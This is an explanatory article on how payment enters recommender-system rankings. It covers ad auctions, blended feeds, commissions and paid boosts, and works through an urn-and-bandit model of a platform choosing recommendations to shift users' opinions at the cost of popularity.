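# Opinion shaping versus popularity in recommender systems: how payment to influence users trades off against keeping them

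## Why a platform may be paid to show users what they do not want

A recommender system is software that chooses which items each user of an online service sees, and in what order. The items may be videos, posts, news stories, products, restaurants or search results. The definition in Article 3 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (reproduced on the law firm Hannes Snellman's website) is about as broad. It covers any fully or partially automated system that an online platform uses to suggest or prioritise information, or to set its "relative order or prominence", including in the results of a user's own search. The platform is the company that runs the system and earns money from it.

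Most services hold far more items than anyone could look through, so users mostly see what the system places near the top. Some sponsors will pay for a high place, such as a manufacturer with a product to sell, a political campaign, or an owner of the platform who has a cause. Users often don't like the sponsor's item, and a platform that shows it anyway takes the sponsor's money at the risk of losing users to a competitor.

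### How an advertising-funded platform earns money

Most large social networks and search engines charge users nothing and sell their attention to advertisers. Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, took just under 98% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 from advertising ($63.06 billion of $64.60 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth*, 2026).

Advertising revenue is a product of several factors. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, write it for each group of users as

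ad revenue = price of ads × ad load × time per user × number of users.

Ad load is the share of what a user sees that is advertising (their model uses a slightly different measure, time spent on ads per unit of time spent on other content). The two middle factors together give the attention each user supplies, so the formula shortens to users times attention times price.

Meta's advertising revenue is the number of ad impressions (an impression is one display of one ad) multiplied by the average price per ad. For the second quarter of 2026, Meta (2026) reported 14% more impressions than a year earlier and a 12% higher average price. Together these imply a 28% rise in advertising revenue, close to the reported 27%. Daily users grew by only 3%, so each user saw roughly 11% more ads on average. The figures do not show how much of that increase came from longer visits and how much from showing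 ads more often.

The same accounts can be used to estimate roughly what a user is worth. Advertising revenue of $59.4 billion, spread over 3.60 billion daily users, comes to about $16.50 per user for the quarter. This is a worldwide average and ignores the cost of serving the user. On that estimate, if a sponsor's message drove one average user away for good, the sponsor would have to pay around $16.50 a quarter to make up the lost revenue. Advertisers on Facebook and Instagram make no long-term commitments, so revenue can fall quickly when the audience shrinks. Platforms therefore closely track engagement, meaning whatever users do that the platform can count, such as time spent, clicks, likes and return visits.

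### Opinion shaping and popularity

Opinion shaping means choosing recommendations to raise the share of users who hold a given opinion or preference, which could be a taste for one brand of coffee over another or a view on taxation or a candidate. *Influencing Bandits* (Nadkarni, Manjunath and Moharir, 2024) presents two versions of a mathematical model of opinion shaping. In the first, illustrated with restaurant ratings, each new response can shift the population less than the one before. In the second, illustrated with tracking polls, the influence of each response stays constant. The best policy for the platform is the same in both.

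The words "in order to" matter in that definition because opinions can also shift when nobody has paid to shift them. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) simulates a user whose own opinion is −1 on a scale and whose platform keeps recommending content at +1. If the user keeps consuming passively, the opinion drifts furthest and the platform earns most, because the user consumes most. If the user responds by consuming less and less, the opinion returns to −1. The simulation has no sponsor, so a shift in users' opinions is, by itself, poor evidence that somebody paid for it.

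Popularity is how likely users are to choose a platform over a rival. Nadkarni and colleagues liken it to market share, and in their model it determines how visits are split between two platforms.

A platform has to choose between its sponsor's aim and its own popularity when a user prefers a rival product. Suppose a grocery delivery app stocks two brands of coffee, and the maker of brand 1 pays the app to win it more drinkers. A customer who already prefers brand 1 finds it at the top of the app and orders it, which suits both her and the sponsor. The next customer prefers brand 2. Putting brand 1 at the top might win her over, as the sponsor wants, but it might also irritate her, and next week she may order from another app.

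Some notation makes the size of the conflict visible. Sort users into types by the item they currently prefer, so that type 1 prefers item 1, the sponsor's, and type 2 prefers item 2. Write b_ij for the like probability, the chance that a user of type i likes item j when the platform shows it. One of the cases that Nadkarni and colleagues simulated has b_11 = 0.9, b_12 = 0.4, b_21 = 0.6 and b_22 = 0.7. Now take 100 visits, half from each type, and compare two policies:

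- Showing favourites gives every user the item that the user's type prefers. It earns 45 likes from type 1 and 35 from type 2, or 80 in all.
- Pushing gives every user the sponsor's item. It earns the same 45 likes from type 1 but only 30 from type 2, or 75 in all.

Pushing item 1 loses five likes per hundred visits, all from type 2 users. In this case, it also converts more users to item 1 than any other policy. If type 2 users liked the sponsor's item only one time in ten, pushing it would lose 30 likes per hundred visits. It would also stop helping the sponsor, because in the model a recommendation that users dislike strengthens the other item.

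### Nuisance ads, paid rankings and owners' slant

Money and influence can enter a feed in three ways, which everyday talk about "ads" tends to run together.

The most familiar case is an ad that is merely a nuisance, such as a banner for car insurance between two friends' posts. The posts keep their order, and the user loses only some attention, whether or not the ad changes their mind. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues treat ad load as the equivalent of a price, except that users give up attention instead of money. Their model allows for ads that people enjoy, but it assumes that users always prefer a little more content to a little more advertising.

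A paid change to the ranking alters the recommendations themselves. Google's founders, Brin and Page, worried about this in 1998, before they had a business. An appendix to their *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, which the blogger Battelle (2007) later quoted, describes what their prototype returned for the query "cellular phone". One of the top results was a study of how phone use distracts drivers. It ranked high because the prototype judged a page's importance roughly by counting citations to it on the web. Brin and Page wrote that a search engine that took money for phone ads would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers, and they expected ad-funded search engines to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers".

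A platform's financial interests can skew its ranking even when no seller pays for a particular position. *Platform Recommendation and Competition in Search Markets* (2026) is about a shopping platform that decides how much weight its ranking gives to quality and how much to low prices. Because the platform earns advertising payments and commissions, it has a financial interest in what sellers charge and what buyers choose. The average purchase price can rise if sellers charge more or buyers switch to more expensive products, and the platform can influence both through the weights.

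Slant, the political leaning of what an outlet or feed shows, may have no outside payer. An owner who cares about an election can tilt the feed and accept a smaller audience. The owner is still a sponsor in the sense used above, and the payment is the profit they give up.

These distinctions have some basis in law. The Digital Services Act defines an advertisement as information that a platform presents in return for payment "specifically for promoting that information", whether or not the purpose is commercial, so a campaign's paid message qualifies. An owner's slant does not, and a ranking that favours high-commission products arguably does not either, though both are part of recommender design. Article 34, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, requires very large platforms to assess risks to elections and public debate, among other things, and lists the design of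 recommender systems and the selection of advertisements as separate factors.

Experiments on how users react to more or fewer banners measure their tolerance for the nuisance of banners, not for worse recommendations. Users may tolerate bad recommendations less than banners, because a bad recommendation spoils what they came for. But they may also tolerate them more, because they may not notice them. Brin and Page remarked that even experts find search engines very hard to evaluate, and a user who never sees the better result has little reason to leave.

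### Bandits, games and equilibria

The "bandits" in the title of Nadkarni and colleagues' paper are slot machines, once known as one-armed bandits. A multi-armed bandit is a model of repeated choice among options whose rewards the chooser must learn by trying them. A gambler facing several machines with different, unknown odds gives up a pull on the best machine so far each time they test another, but may settle on the wrong machine if they stop testing too early. Regret is the gap between what a policy achieves and what the best policy would have achieved. If one machine pays out six times in ten and another four times in ten, a gambler who splits 100 pulls evenly between them can expect 50 wins instead of 60, a regret of 10.

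The usual bandit model treats each item in a recommender system as a slot machine with fixed odds and each like as a win. The goal is to collect as many likes as possible. In Nadkarni and colleagues' version, the odds change because the mix of user types shifts in response to what the platform shows. The goal is to end with as many type 1 users as possible, so regret measures missed conversions instead of missed likes.

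With a second platform, the problem becomes a game, a situation in which each player's result also depends on what the others do. An equilibrium is a set of policies, one per platform, where no platform can gain by changing only its own, though the outcome may not be good for anyone.

*Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (2026) describes a case in which several platforms compete for each user by announcing how valuable their recommendations are, and no one checks the announcements. If every platform claims the maximum, one that switched to a more honest figure would not win the user more often. No platform has a reason to switch, so it is an equilibrium for all of them to exaggerate. The announcements then carry no information, and users do no better than if they had picked a platform at random.

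### The open question

Nadkarni and colleagues sketched a game in which two platforms try to shape the opinions of the same population. One tries to increase the number of type 1 users and the other the number of type 2 users, and each user tends to return to the platform that has pleased users of the same type. They noted that a platform interested only in popularity would show users their favourite content, but that this is not always the best way to shape opinions, so each platform faces a trade-off between the two goals. In their simulations, however, both platforms pursued only opinion shaping.

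They left the trade-off for later work. They proposed keeping the two platforms and giving each one separate rewards for opinion shaping and for popularity. The first reward represents money from public relations and advertising, and the second represents the value of keeping current users. They asked whether the platforms would then reach an equilibrium strategy, and what distribution of opinions in the population would accompany it.

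A platform can persuade only the users who still visit it, so it needs popularity to shape opinions, and its best strategy depends on more than which reward is larger. A platform that pushes item 1 hard may lose its type 2 users to the rival and keep mainly those who already preferred item 1. The sponsor would then be paying to convince people who already agree. How soon that happens depends on what the rival shows the users who left.

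## How payment enters a ranking

Sponsors on the largest platforms bid for places in a feed and rarely buy fixed ones. The platform weighs each bid against a forecast of how users will respond, so even a ranking driven by money partly reflects what users like. How much it does so depends on the form of the payment.

### Ad auctions

Google runs a new auction for every search, with separate auctions for the space above the results and for other places on the page. Google's *About Ad Rank* lists six factors in the score that decides each auction: the advertiser's bid, the quality of the ad and the page it leads to, minimum thresholds, the closeness of the competition, the context of the search, and the expected effect of extras such as a phone number. Meta's *Bidding overview* describes a similar calculation for Facebook that combines the bid with the probability that the user will take the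 action the advertiser wants, such as installing an app. On Instagram, Meta calculates a "total value score" from the bid, the estimated chance of that action and the quality of the ad, and the highest score wins.

The companies describe the ingredients without giving an exact formula. A simple version multiplies the bid by the chance of a click and then adds or subtracts something for quality. With invented numbers, per thousand displays:

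| | Bid per click | Chance of a click | Bid × expected clicks | Quality adjustment | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advertiser A | $4.00 | 1% | $40 | −$5 | $35 |
| Advertiser B | $2.50 | 2% | $50 | +$5 | $55 |

B wins with the lower bid. In a generalised second-price auction, a common format for search ads, B pays only what it needs to keep its place. That is $1.50 a click, because 20 clicks at $1.50 plus the $5 adjustment equals A's score of $35. Without the quality adjustments B would have paid $2.00 a click, so the platform gives up $10 per thousand displays to favour the better ad. B's lower price fits Google's advice to advertisers that higher quality often means a lower price per click.

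The thresholds can also leave space unsold. In Google's example, seven advertisers have scores of 80, 50, 30, 10, −10, −30 and −35. An ad needs at least 0 to appear anywhere and at least 40 to appear above the results, so two ads go on top, two go lower down and three don't appear.

Carrion, Wang and colleagues explain in *Blending Advertising with Organic Content in E-commerce via Virtual Bids* that JD.com, a Chinese online retailer, used to rank ads by multiplying each bid by the ad's predicted click rate raised to a power t, which it tuned by experiment. At t = 0 the highest bid wins regardless of the predicted click rate, and raising t gives the click rate more weight relative to the bid. In the example above, leaving quality aside, B overtakes A once t passes about 0.68.

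This kind of scoring makes it cheaper for a sponsor with a cause to reach supporters than opponents. If supporters click on a campaign's message 2% of the time and opponents 0.5% of the time, the campaign has to bid four times as much per click to beat the same rival for an opponent's attention as for a supporter's.

### Blending ads with unpaid items

An auction determines which ad ranks first among ads, but the platform still has to decide how the ads compare with everything else. Platforms commonly rank ads and unpaid ("organic") posts separately and then blend the two lists, according to *MIRT* (Elahi, Soumalias and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the University of Illinois Chicago and Meta.

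One way to blend them is to earn as much as possible without letting engagement fall below a floor:

maximise Σ x_ij r_ij, subject to Σ x_ij e_ij ≥ E.

Here x_ij is the probability that user i sees item j, r_ij is the revenue the platform expects from that display, e_ij is the engagement it expects, and E is the floor on total engagement. Each user's probabilities add up to one. To solve the problem, the platform gives engagement a weight λ, shows each user the item with the highest r_ij + λe_ij, and raises λ until total engagement reaches E. This final λ is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, which equals the revenue the platform would gain by lowering the floor one unit.

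Suppose the maker of brand 1 coffee pays the grocery app 3 cents each time it shows the brand, and take the same 100 visits as before, half from each type of customer. Showing everyone brand 1 yields $3.00 and 75 likes, while showing each customer their favourite yields $1.50 and 80 likes. If the app sets a floor of 78 likes, it can push brand 1 on only 20 of type 2 customers' 50 visits, for total revenue of $2.10. Raising the floor to 79 would remove ten more paid displays and reduce revenue by 30 cents. So λ is 30 cents per like, and an app that values a like at more than that should stop pushing brand 1 to type 2 customers. If those customers liked brand 1 only one time in ten, each push would lose 0.6 of a like instead of 0.1, and the app should stop once a like was worth more than 5 cents.

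Basu, Chatterjee and Saha (2016), in *Constrained Multi-Slot Optimization for Ranking Recommendations*, wrote the problem the other way round for feeds like LinkedIn's. They maximised expected clicks subject to minimums for revenue and for the number of times users see a chosen class of items. Each item's score is then its click probability, plus a multiplier times its expected revenue, plus a second multiplier if it belongs to the chosen class. (They also added a small quadratic term to make the computation easier.) The revenue multiplier is the number of clicks given up per dollar, so it is essentially the reciprocal of λ, and would be about 3.3 likes per dollar in the coffee example. The method suits a company with millions of users because it can compute the two multipliers centrally and then solve a small separate problem for each user.

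Basu and colleagues' second floor does not depend on an advertiser. They give news articles as an example of a class that a business might want users to see more of. An owner who wanted to promote a cause could set the same kind of floor, and the second multiplier would measure how many clicks were lost for each extra display.

JD.com later replaced its dial with a price. For the recommended products on its product pages, Carrion and colleagues add a "virtual bid" to every advertiser's bid, which represents what the platform itself would pay for one click. They note that this is equivalent to maximising ad revenue subject to a minimum click rate. Managers find it hard to say what a click is worth to them, so the team used past data to compute the best average click value and the best average revenue that the system could reach if it pursued each alone. They then picked the virtual bid that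 came closest to both at once. The method is practical, and the system served all traffic in JD.com's mobile app. But it counts only clicks on ads and does not measure whether customers come back, so the virtual bid it picks may be far from the one that would maximise profit over several years.

Newer systems adjust the trade-off case by case. In *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets*, Rashid and Yoganarasimhan (2026) worked with an Android app store where showing six ads instead of one raised revenue by 43% and cut app installs by up to 5%. Their rule combines recent revenue and installs into one score for each search query and picks the number of ads that scores best. It shows fewer ads where ads rarely lead to installs. In a trial with 22.3 million users, it earned about as much as always showing five ads, with roughly 3% more installs. *Session-Level Dynamic Ad Load Optimization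 using Offline Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a system that changes the number of ads during a single visit. In *Constraint-Aware Generative Re-ranking for Multi-Objective Optimization in Advertising Feeds* (2026), revenue, engagement and fixed business rules together determine the order of a feed that handles over a billion requests a day.

Blending two finished lists ignores how neighbouring items affect each other. A friend's hiking post may make people likelier to click on an ad for outdoor equipment just below it, while several similar ads in a row tire them. Elahi and colleagues therefore rank everything together and assign a set value to each engagement with an unpaid post. But under this joint ranking, an advertiser that raises its bid may move up the page, away from the helpful post, and lose clicks, which gives advertisers a reason to misstate what a click is worth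 to them. In simulations of earlier systems of this sort, advertisers could gain more than 10% by doing so.

The proposed remedy is to generate several complete feeds without looking at the bids, then use the bids to choose one. Each advertiser pays the amount by which its ad reduces the value of the other ads and the unpaid posts. If those are worth 50 cents without the ad and 46 cents with it, the advertiser pays 4 cents. Lost engagement therefore affects the ad's price as well as its rank. The tests used synthetic data, so they don't show how much this would change a real feed.

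### Commissions and credibility

A platform that earns a commission gets nothing from a recommendation that users ignore. Commissions vary even among shopping sites. *Data, Competition, and Digital Platforms* (Bergemann and Bonatti, 2024) reports that Amazon's commissions average 15% of the product's price and Tmall's around 5%, while Taobao, which like Tmall belongs to Alibaba, charges nothing for completed sales and relies on paid placement for revenue.

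Lee (2021), in *Optimal Recommender System Design*, worked out how far a platform can favour paying sellers before users stop following its recommendations. In his example, a shopper is looking for bug spray on Amazon, where there are two brands and one sponsored slot. Each brand suits the shopper with probability q, which is below one half. A brand that suits him is worth v to him and one that doesn't is worth −v, so without guidance he buys neither. Amazon knows which brands suit him, but only the seller of each brand knows its profit per sale, which lies between 0 and 1.

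Suppose Amazon sells the slot to the highest bidder, with a minimum bid of one half. The shopper learns nothing about the spray except that its seller paid, so he ignores the slot, and the sellers stop bidding for it.

Amazon can repair this by giving the winner a discount of k times v if its product suits the shopper, and adding an equal surcharge if it doesn't. (Lee writes k as λ, but it is not the price of engagement above.) Sellers of suitable products now bid more and win more often, so the slot carries some information. For v = 1, a discount of about 0.08 is enough to make the shopper follow the recommendation if q = 0.4, but it must be about 0.28 if q = 0.2. Amazon has to give more weight to suitability over money when the shopper is initially more sceptical.

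Amazon earns the most by choosing the smallest discount at which shoppers still follow its advice. At that discount, only half of the sponsored products suit them. They are willing to follow the advice because, on average, they neither gain nor lose by doing so.

In the general model, the platform recommends the seller with the highest score, provided that score isn't negative. The score is the revenue the platform can expect to extract from the seller, minus a "cost of persuasion". When the shopper has a good alternative to buying, that cost is a multiplier times the gap between the value of the alternative and the value of the product. A poor match therefore lowers a seller's score and a good match raises it, much as engagement does in a blended feed. The platform can rank by expected revenue alone when the alternative is about as good as an average product, because the cost is then zero,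 or when the shopper is certain to buy something.

Lee's platform is a monopoly, but a shopper may still have a good alternative, for example because there is a rival site. The analysis depends heavily on the assumption that the shopper understands the ranking rule and correctly judges how often paid recommendations are good. If the shopper overrates them, the platform can exploit that shopper for longer.

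Users may also learn from disappointment. Dütting, Henzinger and Weber (2018), in *On the Pricing of Recommendations and Recommending Strategically*, study a recommender who works purely for pay and a listener who trusts her less after each irrelevant suggestion. They prove that her expected profit stays finite over an unlimited number of recommendations, even if a single success restores trust completely. Suppose her first recommendation has a 50% chance of producing a sale, and each failure halves the chance for the next. She then has about a 29% chance of never making a sale, and she faces the same risk again after every success. She can expect roughly two and a half sales in total, however long she continues. Her profit can grow without limit only if trust also recovers while she makes no recommendations.

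### A platform's own content

*Dynamic Recommendation Bias* (Drugov and Jeon, 2026) shows why a platform funded by subscriptions, with no money from advertisers or sellers, might still recommend something other than what each user likes best. The platform it models resembles Netflix. It offers its own content and another company's, pays that company a fixed fee, and charges users a subscription. In a single period, the platform has nothing to gain from biased recommendations, because worse recommendations lower what users will pay.

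With two periods, the platform also has to consider the next negotiation. Users don't know which content suits them and infer it partly from what the platform recommended last time. If the platform recommends its own content more often, more users come to believe that they prefer it. The platform would then lose less if talks with the other company failed, so it can negotiate a better fee. But the platform also wants users to expect a lot from next period's full catalogue, which gives it a reason to steer them towards whichever content is better on average. The weight on this second motive is the platform's bargaining power α, which ranges from 0 to 1, and the weight on the first is 1 − α.

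If the two catalogues are equally good, honest recommendations would send half of the users to each. Under the model's formula, the platform sends two thirds of users to its own content when α is 0.8, and all of them when α is two thirds or less. The platform can also be biased against its own content. If the other company's content is better, and honest recommendations would send 40% of users to the platform's own, a platform with an α of 0.9 sends only about 35% there.

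Neither firm profits from this. Users expect the bias and pay less for the first subscription, and the platform would promise not to bias its recommendations if anyone could check. The result depends on having a single platform and users who recognize its motives. Still, it gives reason to doubt that subscriptions alone make recommendations neutral.

### Paid boosts and chat assistants

Netflix pays fixed fees for content. Drugov and Jeon point out that a platform paying per use would have a more direct reason to bias its recommendations, since it could steer users towards content with lower royalties.

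Spotify's Discovery Mode, announced in 2020, turns that incentive into a product. An artist or label selects songs, and Spotify recommends them more often in settings such as radio and autoplay, where its software chooses the next track. Unlike a banner, this boost changes the unpaid list itself. Spotify charges no upfront fee but, on the terms it has given artists, keeps 30% of the recording royalties from streams in those settings. An artist therefore needs about 43% more streams there to break even. If every artist joined, the boosts would largely cancel out while the royalties stayed lower. Spotify said at launch that it would quickly stop boosting songs that did badly with listeners, so here too the payment counts alongside predicted response.

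In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT for American users of the free version and of Go, its cheapest subscription. It said that ads would be labelled and appear separately below the answer, that they would not influence the answer, and that advertisers would not see users' conversations. Under these rules, the conversation still helps select the ad.

Researchers have also designed systems without that separation. *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) proposes an auction for a place inside a chatbot's reply. Unpaid material competes with the ads on relevance, and a minimum price protects revenue. In the paper's tests, the unpaid material raised relevance most when the available ads had little to do with the question. No company uses this design, but it would make the reply a kind of blended feed in which readers would find it much harder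 to tell ads from unpaid material.

### What sponsors pay for

Very few of these payments depend on whether anybody changed their mind. Meta bills advertisers for impressions, clicks or other actions, and lets them choose which result its software should aim for. An advertiser can ask for a thousand daily viewers for about $10, or for app installs at about $10 each. A list of campaign objectives that Meta has since replaced paired "brand awareness" by default with "ad recall lift", a measure of whether people remember an ad. People can remember an ad for a candidate without preferring the candidate.

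Advertisers also leave most of the targeting to the platform. They set a budget and a goal, such as clicks or sales, and the platform's software uses that goal to decide whom to show the ad to. Bergemann and Bonatti cite estimates that over 80% of digital advertising now works this way.

In the coffee example, that measure leads the platform to target the wrong customers. Suppose the maker of brand 1 pays 10 cents per like instead of 3 cents per display. Showing brand 1 to a type 1 customer then earns 9 cents on average, and showing it to a type 2 customer earns 6. A platform with a limited budget will start with type 1 customers, who already prefer brand 1. Paying per display doesn't help, because the platform earns 3 cents from either type but loses likes only when it shows brand 1 to type 2 customers. With the floor at 80 likes, every paid display goes to a type 1 customer.

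Paying per sale has a similar flaw. If a customer would have bought brand 1 half the time anyway, and a recommendation raises that to 60%, five of every six sales that earn a commission would have happened without the recommendation. The sponsor wants to buy the extra 10 percentage points. Dütting and colleagues find that a fair price for a recommendation is proportional to the extra profit it brings, but they prove that no pricing rule can make the seller report that profit truthfully. The seller knows its margin and its usual sales, and gains by understating the extra profit.

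None of this removes the incentive to shape opinions. A sponsor that runs its own experiments can find that its ads change nothing and spend its budget elsewhere, so a platform that hopes to keep the sponsor has some reason to care whether the ads work. But this incentive is delayed and weakened, and in the meantime the platform earns just as much from clicks by people who are already convinced. An owner with a cause has no such contract to satisfy and can instruct the ranking team to target people who disagree.

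## How one platform can shift opinions

Targeting people who disagree works only if they respond well to what they see. Nadkarni and colleagues worked out the best strategy for a platform that has no rival and aims only to win supporters for the sponsor's item, item 1. Sometimes the platform should show everyone item 1, but in other cases it wins more supporters for item 1 by showing people item 2.

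### The urn

The model keeps track of the population with an imaginary urn of balls in two colours, one for each type. If 60 of 100 balls are type 1, then 60% of the population prefers item 1, and the next visitor is of type 1 with probability 0.6. Each visit has four steps:

1. A user arrives, and the platform sees the user's type.
2. The platform shows item 1 or item 2.
3. The user likes the item, with probability b_ij, or dislikes it. There is no neutral response.
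4. The response changes the urn.

Nadkarni and colleagues give two rules for the last step. Under decreasing influence, every visit adds a ball. Under constant influence, the number of balls stays the same, and a ball changes colour when the response goes against the visitor's type. For a type 1 user, the rules work like this (for type 2 they are the mirror image):

| Response of a type 1 user | Decreasing influence | Constant influence |
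| --- | --- | --- |
| Likes item 1 | Adds a type 1 ball | No change |
| Dislikes item 1 | Adds a type 2 ball | A type 1 ball becomes type 2 |
| Likes item 2 | Adds a type 2 ball | A type 1 ball becomes type 2 |
| Dislikes item 2 | Adds a type 1 ball | No change |

Under decreasing influence, opinions become harder to change because the urn keeps growing. One new ball moves the share by about half a percentage point in an evenly split urn of 100 balls, but by only about a twentieth of a point once the urn holds 1,000. A ball can be added even if the visitor hasn't changed her mind. In the restaurant example, a diner may still prefer restaurant 2 after posting a good review of restaurant 1, but her review makes the next customer more likely to prefer restaurant 1. Constant influence is closer to changing individual minds, as when a pollster questions the same focus group repeatedly.

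### The best policy

Let p be the probability that the platform shows item 1 to a type 1 user, and q the probability that it shows item 2 to a type 2 user. Showing favourites is then (p, q) = (1, 1), and pushing is (1, 0).

If the platform shows item 1 to a type 1 user under decreasing influence, it gains a type 1 ball when she likes the item, which happens with probability b11. If it shows her item 2, it gains a type 1 ball when she dislikes the item, which happens with probability 1 − b12. So it should show her item 1 only if b11 > 1 − b12, or equivalently b11 + b12 > 1.

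Showing item 1 to a type 2 user adds a type 1 ball with probability b21, while showing him item 2 adds one with probability 1 − b22. The platform should therefore show him item 2, his favourite, only if b21 + b22 < 1.

Constant influence leads to the same two conditions. Showing a type 1 user item 1 loses a ball with probability 1 − b11, and showing her item 2 loses one with probability b12, so item 1 is the safer choice when b11 + b12 > 1. The comparison for type 2 users doesn't change.

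Both conditions amount to showing item 1 to any user type whose two like probabilities add up to more than 1, and item 2 to any type whose probabilities add up to less than 1. Whichever item they prefer, users who are easy to please should see the one the sponsor wants them to favour, and users who are hard to please should see the one the sponsor wants them to reject.

The policy doesn't depend on the current split of the population either, so the platform never has to change it as opinions move. Nadkarni and colleagues derive the policy by maximizing the gain at the next visit, then prove that it also maximizes the long-run share of type 1 users.

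That long-run share depends on two quantities:

d1 = p(1 − b11) + (1 − p)b12

d2 = q(1 − b22) + (1 − q)b21

Here d1 is the chance that a visit by a type 1 user helps item 2, and d2 is the chance that a visit by a type 2 user helps item 1. If z is the share of type 1 users, the flows in the two directions balance when z × d1 = (1 − z) × d2. The share therefore settles at

z = d2 / (d1 + d2).

The starting split does not affect the eventual proportions. This differs from the classic urn of the mathematician George Pólya, in which every draw adds a ball of the colour drawn, so a lucky early run can permanently tilt the proportions.

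In case A in the table below, the like probabilities (b11, b12, b21, b22) are (0.9, 0.4, 0.2, 0.6). Type 1's probabilities add up to 1.3 and type 2's to 0.8, so the best policy is to show users their favourites. This gives d1 = 0.1 and d2 = 0.4, and a long-run share of 0.4/0.5, or 80%. Showing item 1 to everyone would lower d2 to 0.2 and the share to 67%. The sponsor would end up with fewer supporters because type 2 users like item 1 only two times in ten but dislike their own favourite four times in ten.

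Case D has the probabilities (0.7, 0.1, 0.6, 0.6). The sums are 0.8 and 1.2, so the platform should show type 1 users item 2 and type 2 users item 1. That gives d1 = 0.1 and d2 = 0.6, and a share of 0.6/0.7, or 86%. Type 2 users lose nothing, since they like both items equally often, but type 1 users get an item they like one time in ten instead of one they like seven times in ten. The platform does this because type 1 users would dislike item 1 on three visits in ten, and each time that would shift their preference toward item 2. When shown item 2, they like it and change their preference on only one visit in ten. On the other nine, disliking it confirms their preference for item 1.

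The simulations covered two other cases, and the formula gives the long-run results for all four:

| Case | b11, b12, b21, b22 | Best policy | Type 1 share, best policy | Showing favourites | Pushing item 1 | Likes per 100 visits, best policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9, 0.4, 0.2, 0.6 | Show favourites | 80% | 80% | 67% | 84 |
| B | 0.9, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 | Push item 1 | 86% | 75% | 86% | 86 |
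| C | 0.7, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 | Show everyone item 2 | 83% | 63% | 50% | 17 |
| D | 0.7, 0.1, 0.6, 0.6 | Show each type the other's item | 86% | 57% | 67% | 17 |

The last column shows the likes once the population has settled. In case D, showing favourites would get about 66 likes per hundred visits, so the best shaping policy loses roughly three quarters of them. The single-platform model has no penalty for this, because users keep arriving however much they dislike what they see.

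Nadkarni and colleagues also extend decreasing influence to a catalogue of N items with N types of user. A user who dislikes her favourite adds a ball for one of the other N − 1 items at random, so the sponsor gets on average only 1/(N − 1) of the benefit. The platform should show a type i user item 1 if b_i1 > (1 − b_ii)/(N − 1), and otherwise the user's favourite. If case A had four items instead of two, the right-hand side for type 2 users would fall from 0.4 to 0.13. That is below their 0.2 chance of liking item 1, so pushing item 1 would become the best policy for them.

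In the model, the platform should show type 1 users item 1 only if they like it more reliably than they dislike the worst alternative. Otherwise, it should show them the worst alternative. This odd result is more likely with a larger catalogue, because among thousands of items there is probably one that a given user would dislike 95% of the time. That is a good reason to be suspicious of how the model treats dislikes.

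### How long it takes

The two influence rules lead to the same long-run share at very different speeds. If s is the long-run share, z(0) the starting share and N0 the number of balls at the start, the expected share after t visits is

- s + (z(0) − s) × (1 + t/N0)^−(d1 + d2) under decreasing influence, and
- s + (z(0) − s) × e^(−t(d1 + d2)/N0) under constant influence.

Suppose case A starts with 100 balls, evenly split, so the platform's share can rise 30 points, from 50% to the 80% given by the long-run formula. Under constant influence, the platform closes half of that gap in about 140 visits and nine tenths in about 460. Under decreasing influence, it needs about 300 visits to close half and about 9,900 to close nine tenths, so a campaign that ends after 1,000 visits would get 71% of the population instead of 80%.

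These are averages. Under decreasing influence, every run eventually settles at s, though Nadkarni and colleagues' simulations show that a run can first move far from the average path. Under constant influence, the share never settles completely. With 100 balls in case A, it fluctuates around 80%, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points.

### Learning the like probabilities

A platform that starts without data on its users doesn't know the four like probabilities, so it has to try out items and watch the responses. This is a pair of ordinary two-armed bandits, one for each user type, in which a "win" is a response that helps item 1. For type 1 users, one arm gives a win with probability b11 and the other with probability 1 − b12, so the gap between the arms is Δ1 = |b11 + b12 − 1|. For type 2 users, the gap is Δ2 = |b21 + b22 − 1|. Each wrong choice for a type 1 user loses Δ1 of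 a type 1 ball on average, and regret is the sum of these losses.

Explore-then-commit is the simplest way to learn. The platform shows items at random for the first m visits, estimates the like probabilities, and then follows the policy that would be best if the estimates were exact. Nadkarni and colleagues bound its regret only for symmetric cases, in which b11 = b22 and b12 = b21. Over T visits, regret is at most

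mΔ1/2 + (T − m)Δ1 × e^(−mΔ1²/8).

The first term is the regret from showing items at random, which is wrong half the time. The second is the regret from committing to the wrong policy, multiplied by a bound on the chance of doing so. Setting m = 8 ln(T)/Δ1² makes the total at most (4/Δ1) ln(T) plus a remainder. (The paper's theorem gives a remainder that shrinks like 1/T, but substituting m into the bound gives a constant of up to Δ1, which makes no practical difference.) The regret is therefore logarithmic, so multiplying the number of visits by ten adds only a fixed amount to it.

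In one simulated case, the like probabilities are 0.9 for favourites and 0.7 for the other item, so the gap is 0.6. With 1,000 visits, the formula gives about 154 exploratory visits and guarantees a regret below 47 balls. Choosing at random throughout would give a regret of 300 balls. With a gap of 0.2, the formula gives about 1,380 exploratory visits, more than the platform has. The platform needs to know T in advance, and nobody has worked out the best m for asymmetric cases.

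Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, does not need a fixed exploration period. For each like probability, the platform keeps a distribution of plausible values, starting with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. At each visit it draws one value at random from each distribution, acts as though the draws were true, and updates the distribution for the item it showed. After 8 likes in 10 showings, the draws average 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.12. After 80 likes in 100, they average 0.79 with a standard deviation of 0.04. As the draws vary less, the platform experiments less.

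Nadkarni and colleagues prove a logarithmic bound for this method too, but it contains the factor 1/(f1(1 − f1)), where f1 is the fraction of type 1 visits on which the platform shows item 1. The proof treats f1 as a constant. However, a platform that learns well eventually shows type 1 users the same item almost every time, so f1 approaches 0 or 1 and the factor becomes very large, which weakens the bound.

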